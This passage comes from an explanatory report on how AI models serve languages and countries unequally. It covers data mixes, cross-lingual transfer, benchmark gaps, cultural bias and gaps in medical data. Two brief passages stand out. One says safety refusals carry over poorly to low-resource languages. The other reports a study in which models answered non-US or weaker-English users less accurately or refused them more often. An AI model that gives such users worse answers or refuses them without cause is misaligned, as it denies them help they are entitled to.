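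Earlier work on models trained on a single collection of text found that repeating the text up to four times was nearly as good as adding new text, and that repetition stopped helping after about 40 passes. Sedova and colleagues found that scarce text mixed with English could usefully be repeated 15 to 20 times, because the constant supply of new English text slows overfitting. But the best number of repetitions fell as models grew, and their largest model had only 805 million weights. Leading systems are many times larger, so their limit may be lower.

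Developers who want to help small languages usually cap how many times a model trains on the same text. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) allowed at most six passes through any language's text. In the worked case, that rule would limit the small language to 6 billion tokens, or 1.2 percent of training. Training for *mmBERT* (2025), a multilingual model for analysing text, began with the larger languages and added smaller ones later, as *a* was lowered from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3. This gave the small languages a large share late in training while limiting them to about five passes.

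Other developers boost small languages only slightly or not at all. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports a test of two settings, roughly *a* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3. The lower setting reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.55 to 3.22 for the low-resource language, but raised it from 7.47 to 8.42 for one of the large languages. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they left the small ones at their natural shares. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of Southeast Asian languages, used a mild adjustment that lowered English from 94.3 to 89.7 percent of the training text, the same proportion as in Meta's Llama 2, and left about a tenth for the other ten languages combined.

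### What languages gain and lose by sharing a model

With cross-lingual transfer, a model doesn't have to learn everything again in each language. If it has learned arithmetic from English text, it needs only enough Hausa text to connect Hausa words and sentence patterns with what it has already learned. But all the languages share one set of weights, so an adjustment that improves predictions in one language can make them worse in another.

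Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in 774 training experiments. To measure how much training on language B helps a model with language A, they trained one model on 42 billion tokens of A alone and a second on equal parts of A and B until it predicted A as well as the first. If the second model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in A, then B had neither helped nor hurt, and the pair scored 0. A positive score meant the second model needed less text in A than the first, and a negative score meant it needed more. They measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table.

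English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Sharing a script helped more than belonging to the same language family, perhaps because languages with the same script share tokens. But typical pairs interfered with each other, with a negative average score even for pairs with the same script (−0.23) and a lower one for pairs with different scripts (−0.39). Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. These results assume that there are tens of billions of tokens of text in the target language. A language with 1 billion tokens doesn't have that much text, so the realistic alternative to adding a partner language is to repeat the existing text more times.

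Longpre and colleagues also estimated what it takes to add languages without losing quality. They modelled the average penalty in a language as

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^β

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the size of the model, *D* the amount of text per language, and the other symbols are constants. The positive exponent 0.11 means that more languages need a larger model. The negative exponent −0.04 means that each language then needs slightly less text, because of transfer. Going from 50 languages to 200, for example, would require a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Since there are four times as many languages, each can manage with 32 percent less text than before.

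Saving a third helps, but it isn't nearly enough for a language with a thousandth as much text as English. These experiments also gave every language an equal share and left out the effects of repetition, so their results apply better to languages with plenty of text than to low-resource ones.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, are more optimistic about adding languages. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 40 percent of them English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When each of the other languages kept its natural share, the average penalty in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the penalty in the other large languages also stayed about the same. Boosting the small languages with *a* at about 0.3 raised the penalty for other languages by up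 to about 0.1. They blame the poor quality of the scarce text, which fits the contamination that Penedo and colleagues found when they sorted web pages by language.

This result is good news mainly for the large languages. At natural shares, the languages added last get almost no training, so the experiment shows that including them does little harm to the others, not that the model works well in them. Still, it removes one excuse for leaving them out. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) supports this with a proof that the capacity a model needs for its internal representations of text has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 requires no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The paper still reports losses in practice, which varied with the amount of data and computing power.

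Large amounts of English don't seem to harm a model's performance in other languages by themselves. Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English until it made up 60 percent of the total, and the other languages did about as well as before. They got worse when English replaced their text. For a group of Slavic languages, adding English worked as well as adding Russian until the added language took up more than half of training. Beyond that point, with very little text left in the other languages, Russian was slightly better, and a mix of the two was best. Speakers of a small language related to a large one may therefore be better off than the amount of text in their language would suggest.

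Transfer also affects who can build a model. Longpre and colleagues compared training a new model in one language with continuing to train an existing multilingual one. The multilingual start was better until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A community with 1 billion tokens would have to repeat them more than a hundred times to get that far, so it will nearly always do better to adapt a model someone else has built. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) go too far in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* when they write that "there is no workaround" for missing text. Transfer is a partial workaround, but it makes communities dependent on the few organizations that train large multilingual models.

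### Fine-tuning and safety training in a few languages

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so its language mix is easier to change. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small open model for European languages, compared three mixes for this stage and chose equal shares for all the languages, repeating examples in those that had too few. But people have to write or translate those examples, and it is harder to recruit people who can judge answers in Wolof than in English. Developers with mostly English examples rely on the model to apply what it learns from them to other languages.

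A model that learns to answer questions in English will often do the same in Hausa, since questions and answers take a similar form in both languages. Safety training carries over less reliably. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon, by showing them examples. To refuse the same request in Wolof, the model has to connect it with examples in other languages. If it understands Wolof well enough to follow the request but not to make that connection, it may give a dangerous answer that it would have withheld in English. It may also refuse harmless questions that it has misread.

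Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, note that models' performance on safety tests varies across languages. They warn that people who gain access to AI in poorly served languages could therefore face more of its harms. A company that tests mainly in English would be slow to notice these harms.

### Test scores by language

The broadest comparison comes from MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 29 languages. Daepp and Slaughter averaged the scores of 15 models. The average was 64.6 percent for the 12 languages of the Americas and Europe, 58.1 percent for the 12 of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 percent for the five of Africa. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, however, so these averages are a poor guide to the best models.

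Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of school and university questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. Random guessing would give a score of 25 percent.

| Model | English | Average of 16 African languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 90.6 | 75.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 88.6 | 62.2 | 26.4 |
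| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8 | 51.1 | 34.7 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 77.4 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are much stronger, so the differences between subjects are now more informative than the scores themselves. In elementary mathematics, GPT-4o scored 95 percent in English and 80 percent in the African languages. In geography it scored 92 and 58 percent, and in microeconomics 97 and 58 percent. The questions were the same in every language, so the high English scores suggest that the model had learned most of the facts it needed but often failed to use them when asked in an African language. Arithmetic may suffer less because numerals look the same in most languages and the vocabulary is small.

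An average across African languages also hides large differences between them. Somide collected GPT-4o's results on general knowledge, logical inference and mathematics. The model scored 74 percent in Swahili and 69 percent in Hausa, but 45 percent in Lingala, 42 percent in Twi and 37 percent in Wolof. All five languages use the Latin alphabet, but Swahili and Hausa have much more text online. This fits the claim about training data, although five languages are too few to establish it.

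### Faults of translated tests

Nearly all these comparisons use translated questions, because asking the same thing in every language makes the scores comparable. The method has several faults, which don't all bias the scores in the same direction.

Some flaws in multilingual tests make the gap between English and other languages look larger than it is. A mistranslated question can have no correct answer, so the model loses the point whatever it answers. Technical terms are especially hard to translate. If a language has no settled word for "elasticity of demand", the translator has to invent one, and even an economist who speaks the language might not recognize it. The English questions have also often been on the web for years, so a model may have been trained on them and their answers, which would raise its English score more than its scores in other languages.

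Other faults in the tests make the gap look smaller than it is. Translators tend to stay close to the English sentence, and a model trained mostly on English may handle such text better than what people ordinarily write. In a multiple-choice test the model only has to pick a letter, so a model that reads Hausa well but writes it badly can still get full marks, even though a clinic that wants a leaflet in Hausa needs it to write well. Many people would also rather speak to a phone than type, and written tests miss the speech-recognition errors that add to the model's own. Languages without a translated test, which are probably among the worst served, don't appear in the averages.

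Test questions first written in English tend to cover what American schools and universities teach, so a high score on the Yoruba version is no evidence that the model knows much about Nigeria.

### Where the gap is closing

Newer tokenizers split text in some languages into far fewer tokens. Câmara compared OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 tokenizers on the same text. Hindi went from needing 5.4 times as many tokens as English to 1.5 times, Bengali from 6.1 to 1.7, and Tamil from 9.6 to 2.3. Amharic fell only from 10 to 6.8, and Nigerian Pidgin barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.13. Google and Meta have since shown with Amharic that developers can reduce the token count for a neglected script by making room for it in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the remaining gaps partly reflect developers' priorities.

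The gap has also narrowed on translated exam questions. OpenAI released the two models in the AfriMMLU comparison, GPT-4o and o1-preview, within a few months of each other in 2024. The later model, o1-preview, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It scored 2 points higher than GPT-4o in English and 13 points higher in the African languages. Part of that narrowing was inevitable, because GPT-4o already scored 89 percent in English, which left little room for improvement. But the gap also shrank in relative terms. GPT-4o made 3.3 times as many errors in the African languages as in English, and o1-preview made 2.6 times as many.

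The same ceiling makes it hard to judge newer models on old tests. As English scores approach 100 percent, the gap between English and other languages on any fixed set of questions has to shrink, even if a harder set would show it just as wide. Progress is most credible for languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Hindi and Swahili, and for tasks that depend on reasoning or on facts available in English. It is less certain for writing well in a small language, which a model cannot learn by reasoning in English.

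Developers now list many more languages for their models. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* reports more than 140 for Google's Gemma 3 and more than 200 languages and dialects for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Listing a language does not guarantee quality. In 2024, GPT-4o could answer in Wolof, but it got almost two-thirds of the test questions wrong.

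## What models know and assume about different cultures and places

A model can write good Amharic and still know little about life in Ethiopia. If a woman in Addis Ababa asks a chatbot to plan a New Year lunch for her family and write the invitations, it may not know what Ethiopian families eat at New Year. It may know this but plan the lunch for 1 January, although the Ethiopian New Year falls in September. Or it may get the food and the date right but write the invitations in the breezy tone of an American office party, which her grandparents would find rude.

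A model may lack facts about a place, assume another society's customs, or lean towards one population in its values or style. More data or a web search can supply missing facts, and users can often correct a wrong assumption by naming their country. These remedies help less with values and style, where there is no correct answer to look up.

The difference between missing facts and wrong assumptions comes from the way a model predicts text. When a question doesn't name a country, the probability of an answer is in effect an average over the countries that the question might be about:

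*P*(answer | question) = Σ*c* *P*(*c* | question) × *P*(answer | question, *c*)

A model that lacks facts about Ethiopia has a poor estimate of *P*(answer | question, *c*), where *c* is the country. A model that defaults to the wrong setting may have a good estimate of it, but gives Ethiopia a tiny weight, *P*(*c* | question), because few of its training pages came from there. Chatbots also tend to give the most likely answer instead of varying their answers in proportion to the probabilities. If 70 percent of the training text about New Year concerns 1 January, a chatbot may answer 1 January nearly every time.

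Training data can therefore cause all of these failures, but so can fine-tuning and developers' other decisions. During fine-tuning, a rater unfamiliar with Ethiopian food can't tell a correct answer about it from an invented one, and may prefer whichever sounds more confident. Raters also tend to favor answers that reflect the customs and tone they are used to. Developers decide whom to hire as raters, whether to tell the model where the user is, whether it can search the web and which opinions it should decline to give. Researchers nearly always test finished models, which combine the effects of all these decisions, so they have measured the failures much better than they have identified the causes.

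### Everyday life

Bengio and colleagues report that models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. These figures are averages over 16 models tested on *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of things that people in a place take for granted and rarely write down, such as what snacks small children eat or which holiday brings the whole family together. Local people proposed questions, and the team kept 500 that made sense in every country. Usually five people from each of 16 countries and regions then answered each question. A model's answer about a place counts as correct if it matches any answer given by the people from there.

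The contrast exaggerates how much less the models know about Ethiopia, because they answered the American questions in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, which most of them handle badly. Bengio and colleagues don't mention this. When Myung and colleagues asked about Ethiopia in English, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 4 to 40 percent and that of GPT-4 from 26 to 46 percent. GPT-4's best score for any country was 83 percent, so asking in English narrowed the gap between Ethiopia and that country from 57 points to 37. Language therefore accounts for about a third of GPT-4's gap.

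The two Koreas provide a cleaner comparison because they share a language. When asked about each country in Korean, GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. A lack of text about daily life in North Korea, where hardly anyone can publish online, can explain this gap, but a lack of Korean text can't. The scores for Spain and Mexico, which both have plenty of text in Spanish, were only 4 points apart.

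Some companies' models do well on the company's home country. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, scored 79 percent on South Korea, about the same as GPT-4, but it scored 1.5 percent on Ethiopia in Amharic. Models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored highest on China. Both results fit the claim about training data, but local raters and developers who care about the home market would have a similar effect.

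As models improve, they can start to do better in a local language than in English. Most of the models did far worse on questions about northern Nigeria in Hausa than in English, but GPT-4 scored 46 percent in Hausa and 38 percent in English, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a similar advantage in Hausa. Perhaps people writing in Hausa mention details of daily life that English pages about Nigeria leave out, and a model can use them only once it reads Hausa well. In languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish and Chinese, models usually did better than in English.

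The benchmark has weaknesses. All five Ethiopian respondents were men, and three of them didn't know the country's most popular indoor sport. Across all the countries, the most common answer to a question got an average of 3.2 votes out of five, so another local person would also get many questions wrong. The scoring software can miss correct answers in languages whose words take many forms, which may lower the Amharic scores. A multiple-choice version in English avoids that problem and ranked the countries in almost the same order. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the differences between countries are a better guide to the present than the scores themselves.

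### Facts about countries

Official statistics are easier to check than customs. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 statistics about each of some 200 countries, including population, unemployment and access to electricity. They compared the answers with the World Bank's figures. If the model's answer is *a* and the true value is *b*, the error is

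|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

so a model that answers 40 when the true value is 50 has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.346 for high-income countries and rose with each step down the income groups, to 0.480 for low-income countries. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

The World Bank publishes these statistics for nearly every country, including low-income ones, in the same tables, and many of the models had probably trained on them. The 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank were no more accurate than the others. Repetition is a likelier explanation than missing data. Thousands of news articles mention German unemployment, while Malawi's rate may appear in one table and a few reports, and a model seldom learns a number from so few examples.

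Web search can fix much of this. When Moayeri and colleagues gave a model from the Canadian company Cohere access to web search, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between the best- and worst-served income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The model could evidently use the right figures when it had them. But search can't find a custom that nobody has written down, and it has made some models less accurate on questions about local communities.

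Models' knowledge of news events follows a similar pattern. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 questions and answers about events since 2015, most of them in 22 countries. Models were at least 20 points less accurate on 12 of these countries than on the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for the Democratic Republic of Congo. Asking in the local language changed average accuracy by less than 3 points for 10 of the 16 countries where English isn't the main language, but accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea.

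For events before 2023, the rank correlation between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) and the models' accuracy was 0.73, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both. GDP measures the size of an economy, so a large, fairly poor country such as India ranks above New Zealand. The Human Development Index, which combines income per person with schooling and life expectancy, had a weaker correlation of 0.55. This suggests that a country's prominence in the news matters more than how well its people live. *WorldBench* found the reverse for statistics, where errors were more closely related to output per worker than to total GDP. The two studies agree that models know less about poor countries but don't settle why. The evidence from *WorldBench* is stronger because it asks the same questions about every country, whereas the American events in *TiEBe* may be more famous.

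Newer models don't automatically fill old gaps. Almeida and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o overall but only 2 points more accurate on events before 2023, so its advantage came mostly from more recent training data. *ListQA* (2026), which asks models for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, still found that every family and size of model it tested scored lowest on Africa and Asia. South America was among the highest-scoring regions, so the gap doesn't follow income exactly. Because North America accounts for 78 percent of the questions, a model could fail badly on Africa and still get a good overall score. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) also found that all the models it tested were better at checking statements from the richer countries of the Global North than from the Global South.

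One recent benchmark seems to contradict these findings. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked four open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for national statistics about AI, such as the number of research papers, patents and new laws. Of their 35,880 answers, only 27.4 percent were within 10 percent of the true value, and 71.8 percent were confidently wrong. Accuracy was highest for Africa, at 35.1 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for Europe.

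Hung doesn't conclude that the models have better knowledge of Africa, and offers two other explanations. The first is that the dataset covers different statistics in different countries. Figures for the computing power used to train AI exist for only about 20 countries, mostly rich ones, and the models got the statistics on computing power and model size right just 1.8 percent of the time. This explanation is convincing, because it means the questions about rich countries were harder. The second is that the 10 percent margin favours countries with small numbers. This is less convincing, because 10 percent of a small number is also a small margin. Easy guesses may matter more. Many poor countries have probably passed no AI laws, so a model that answers zero for all of them will often be right without any information about them.

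The African advantage is therefore weak evidence of what models have learned. A more useful result is that fewer than one in a thousand answers indicated that the model lacked the information. A civil servant who asks for her country's figures will almost always get a number, whether or not the model has learned the correct one, with no sign of which numbers to trust.

### Answers that fit somewhere else

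A model can have accurate information and still apply it to the wrong place. It may suggest a tax form that doesn't exist in the user's country, or a scan that no nearby clinic can perform. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) examines a simple version of the problem, in which models default to the units and currencies most common in their data. Models can often answer correctly in other units by working through the conversion, but that takes more computing power, so people who use less common systems get slower and more expensive answers.

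Models sometimes assume a country other than the United States. Myung and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers and found that many of those about North Korea described life in South Korea, and 18 percent used words that only South Koreans use. Wrong answers about Azerbaijan described its neighbours in the Caucasus and were sometimes in Turkish. When a model has too little data about a place, it seems to use data about the nearest place that is better recorded. Users may find these mistakes harder to notice than mistakes that assume the United States, because the answers are nearly right.

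Models also answer differently depending on what they can infer about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, 2024) varied the nationality, education and English of the person asking. Three leading models more often gave inaccurate answers, or refused to answer, when the person came from outside the United States or wrote weaker English. A lack of facts can't explain this, since the same model can answer the question correctly for another user. The cause might be training data, if careless English on the web tends to appear beside careless answers, or it might be raters or safety rules.

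Image recognition systems also work better for some countries than for others. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial systems on photographs of household objects from homes of known income around the world. The systems were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on objects from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Much of the gap came from differences in how objects look and where people keep them. For example, soap is a bar in some homes and a pump bottle in others, and not everyone keeps a toothbrush in a bathroom. Photographs with English captions come disproportionately from North America and Britain, so a system trained on them gets many more examples of soap in pump bottles.

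Image recognition has improved greatly since those older systems, and people everywhere have benefited, though Europeans have benefited more. By 2024, accuracy on the standard test photographs had risen about two and a half times as fast as accuracy on photographs from around the world. The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa was about three times as wide for the best models as for the weakest.

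### Comparing a model's values with a country's

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers give a model the same multiple-choice questions and record how often it picks each option, or the probability it assigns to each. They can then calculate how much the model's pattern of answers differs from each country's.

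Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the measure

similarity = 1 − √( ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*) )

where *pᵢ* is the model's share for option *i*, *qᵢ* is the country's share, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two. Identical patterns score 1 and patterns with no overlap score 0. If a model agrees with a statement 90 percent of the time, its similarity is 0.78 to a country where 70 percent of people agree and 0.54 to one where 40 percent do. A model that nearly always picks the same option can't closely match any country whose people disagree with one another, so even the most similar country may not be very similar.

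The tested model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer from a particular country's viewpoint moved its answers closer to that country's, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers, so better language support alone may not make models better at representing different cultures.

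Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of countries' cultural values that political scientists draw from survey data. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the three newer models closer to that country's surveyed position for 71 to 81 percent of countries, depending on the model.

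Training data are only one possible cause of this lean. One of the survey questions behind the map is whether homosexuality is justifiable. A company that trains its model not to disparage gay people will move it towards Sweden on that question, whatever views are most common on the web. Many people would defend that choice, including many in countries where the majority disagrees. Unlike a wrong unemployment rate, a difference from national opinion is therefore not necessarily a fault.

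The main objection to these comparisons is that a model's answers depend on how the question is worded. This is true even of factual questions. The models that Hung tested were right 23.5 percent of the time when asked directly for a figure and 31.7 percent when the question also asked how the country compared with its region. Answers to opinion questions may change more, because there is no correct answer, and few users phrase their questions to a chatbot like a survey. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of exactly which country is most similar. They are better evidence of the general direction, because studies with different models and different measures of distance have found it.

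*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, 2024) asked models to rate places around the world on subjective qualities such as the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of their people. The models gave lower ratings to places with poor living conditions, including most of Africa. The rank correlation between ratings and living conditions, using measures such as infant survival, reached 0.70 in some cases, but the size of the bias varied a great deal between models. Since most models learn from much the same web data, this variation suggests that developers can reduce the bias.

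### Writing with suggestions

Cultural bias in writing style could matter more than bias in opinions, because people use chatbots more often to write than to ask for moral views. In a controlled experiment for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write short English texts on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Only some participants received AI suggestions as they typed.

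The suggestions often favoured American choices, such as pizza and Christmas. They led the Indian participants to write more like Americans, in both what they described and how they described it, and saved the Americans more time than the Indians. The random comparison makes this unusually good evidence that the tool itself changed people's writing, which testing a model alone could not establish. But the experiment covered only one tool and a few short tasks, so it can't show whether years of using AI change how Indians write without it. Some Indians may also want to write in an American style for an American employer.

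### National averages and stereotypes

All these tests treat a country as having one culture, which is false everywhere and especially in the countries that models serve worst. In Ethiopia, for example, fewer than half of people speak Amharic as their first language. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their five respondents for a country sometimes came from a single locality, and that most of the experts who helped build the benchmark were academics fluent in English. Only 2 percent of the respondents for China had lived there all their lives. A model that matched such answers perfectly might suit only educated people in cities.

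The objection is weaker when the differences are large. Disagreement among Ethiopians affects what a perfect score would be, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on North Korea than on South Korea in the same language. The objection doesn't apply to errors in a country's population or unemployment rate. Missing facts are therefore the best-established failure, at least where researchers ask the same question about each country. There is good evidence that models assume the wrong country, but it consists more of examples than of rates. The evidence on values supports only a rough lean towards rich Western countries, which isn't enough to say that a model "has" American or Swedish values.

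Developers who try to make a model's answers more local also risk making them stereotyped. Of the wrong answers about Ethiopia that Myung and colleagues examined, 48 percent were stereotypes. GPT-4 answered almost any question about food in West Java with "seblak", a well-known dish from the region. Stereotyped answers are harder to recognize than generic ones because they can look well informed, especially to raters and developers from elsewhere. Training a model to sound more local could therefore make it worse without anyone at the company noticing.

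### The extra work for users

People use these systems despite their faults and make up for them with extra effort. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase for the rephrasing, checking and waiting that users do when a system doesn't fit their circumstances. They surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, and could classify the complaints of 385.

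Cultural and linguistic problems were the most common kind, at 52 percent. The largest part of this broad category was difficulty with the user's accent or language, which 29 percent reported, while 21 percent said the tools lacked cultural awareness. Slow or weak connections affected 43 percent, and wrong, misleading or unsourced answers affected 34 percent.

The survey had no comparison group in a rich country, where people also complain about wrong answers, so it can't show how much of this burden is specific to Africa. Oyemike and colleagues recruited through social media and professional networks, so the respondents were mostly young and well educated. Their English and phones are probably better than average, so the problems may be worse for other Kenyans and Nigerians.

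About 85 percent of respondents said they check AI's answers, usually with Google. Among those who complained of unreliable answers, 92 percent checked, compared with 81 percent of the others. Respondents with poor connections were slightly less likely to check, perhaps because checking also uses data, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Even so, 79 percent of respondents used AI every day.

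## Data gaps in medicine, farming and weather forecasting

Many useful AI systems learn from X-rays, blood tests, satellite images and temperature readings, with little or no text. Rich countries have more of the hospitals, laboratories, field surveys and weather stations that supply such data. A shortage of measurements can be harder to make up for than a shortage of text. A language model can learn about malaria from English pages and use some of that knowledge in Hausa, but if nobody in a district tests for malaria, the number of cases there isn't recorded in any language.

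### Where medical data come from

A chest X-ray becomes training data only if a hospital has an X-ray machine, stores the image digitally and has someone who can label what it shows. According to the World Bank, high-income countries have 104 radiologists per million people, compared with about one in low-income countries. This shortage means that low-income countries would benefit most from AI that reads scans but produce the fewest labelled scans for training it.

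*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2022 review of 7,314 clinical AI studies. Ten high-income countries supplied 71 percent of the datasets in those studies, and the United States alone supplied 41 percent. About 75 percent of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets*.

The choice of test patients also matters, because testing is the main chance to find a finished system's faults. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reviewed studies of systems advanced enough for real clinical use. Of the 164 studies that reported where their patients came from, 62.2 percent used patients from high-income countries, 32.9 percent from upper-middle-income countries, 4.9 percent from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries. China accounted for 47 studies,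 leaving about seven for all the other upper-middle-income countries, such as Brazil and South Africa. Even in China and the United States, most of the patients came from affluent areas.

Data for systems that analyse photographs of the eye come from a somewhat wider range of countries. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that a quarter of the 192 datasets used to check commercial systems came from low- and middle-income countries. But China supplied 27 datasets and India 15, so very few can have come from other countries in that group. Only about half of the 192 included patients' ages, and a fifth included their ethnicity, so it is hard for a doctor in another country to judge whether those patients resemble her own.

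Medical data don't always come from rich countries, even when most of the research does. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* reviewed models that predict deaths around birth, most of which happen in poorer countries. Asia supplied 21 of the datasets and Africa seven, compared with six each from Europe and North America. Yet about 70 percent of the publications came from European and North American institutions, and only one came from Africa.

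### A British model in Vietnamese hospitals

In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model worked outside the country that supplied its training data. The model used blood tests and vital signs, such as heart rate, to identify patients who probably had COVID-19. Its training data covered about 115,000 visits to Oxford hospitals before the pandemic and 701 by patients with confirmed COVID-19. The team tested it on later patients in Oxford, patients at three other British hospital groups, and patients at two infectious-disease hospitals, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi.

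The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Models trained in Oxford using only the measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also recorded scored between 0.76 and 0.82 in Britain. The best of them scored 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi.

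In Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged 91 percent of the patients who had COVID-19, but also 86 percent of those who didn't. Because three-quarters of the patients there had the disease, 76 percent of the flags were correct, only one percentage point more than if the model had flagged everyone.

The World Bank attributes the drop to differences between the British and Vietnamese populations. Yang and colleagues suggest a further reason, which has little to do with nationality. The British data came from emergency departments, which see everyone from heart patients to people with broken legs. The Vietnamese data came from intensive care units in hospitals that treated severe infections, so the patients without COVID-19 often had a similar illness, such as bacterial pneumonia. A model that has correctly learned how COVID-19 affects the blood can still fail there, because it wasn't trained to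 distinguish COVID-19 from similar illnesses.

Models trained only on Vietnamese patients scored just 0.66 at the hospital that developed them, so local data made up for roughly half of the drop. The other half probably reflects harder cases, though these models were also trained on far fewer patients.

The way data is recorded can also cause failures. One Vietnamese patient's record gave an almost impossibly low haemoglobin level of 11 grams per litre. Someone may have entered a figure in grams per decilitre, which some hospitals use and in which 11 is unremarkable. In Thailand, a Google system that screened eye photographs for damage from diabetes rejected more than 20 percent of the pictures nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. According to the World Bank, the nurses then read those patients' written histories and sent home the ones who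 seemed unlikely to have the condition.

Some models lose much less accuracy when used in a new country. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* reports that a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays was right 84 percent of the time. An earlier system trained on foreign X-rays was right 80 percent of the time on Vietnamese patients. The two models were tested on different images, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far smaller than the one for COVID-19.

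### How common the disease is

A model that recognizes a disease equally well everywhere can still give less reliable results where the disease is rarer. Two figures describe how well it recognizes the disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves alone. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease), the chance that a flagged patient is really ill is

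*sπ* / [*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)]

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. At 20 percent prevalence, 200 patients are ill and the model flags 180 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so 180 of its 260 positive results, or 69 percent, are right. At 2 percent prevalence, it flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 positive results, or about 16 percent, are right. The model and the disease are the same in both cases, but at 2 percent prevalence, a clinic that treats everyone the model flags will mostly be treating healthy people.

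When a model is moved from a rich country to a poor one, the disease it detects may be more or less common there. Tuberculosis is more common in many poor countries, so a positive result there is more likely to be right and a negative result is more likely to be wrong. In the same example, 2.7 percent of patients with a negative result are ill when prevalence is 20 percent, compared with 0.2 percent when prevalence is 2 percent.

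The World Bank reports that an Indian system that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough correctly flagged nine in ten people. Like many published accuracy figures, this one doesn't show how many of the people a clinic flags will turn out to be healthy. A clinic can raise or lower the score at which a model flags a patient, or confirm positive results with a second test. To choose sensibly, it needs to know how common the disease is among its patients, and clinics with poor records often don't have this information.

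Base rates can't explain the Vietnamese result, because the AUROC compares one ill patient with one healthy patient and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Base rates are an additional problem that would affect even a model with a stable AUROC.

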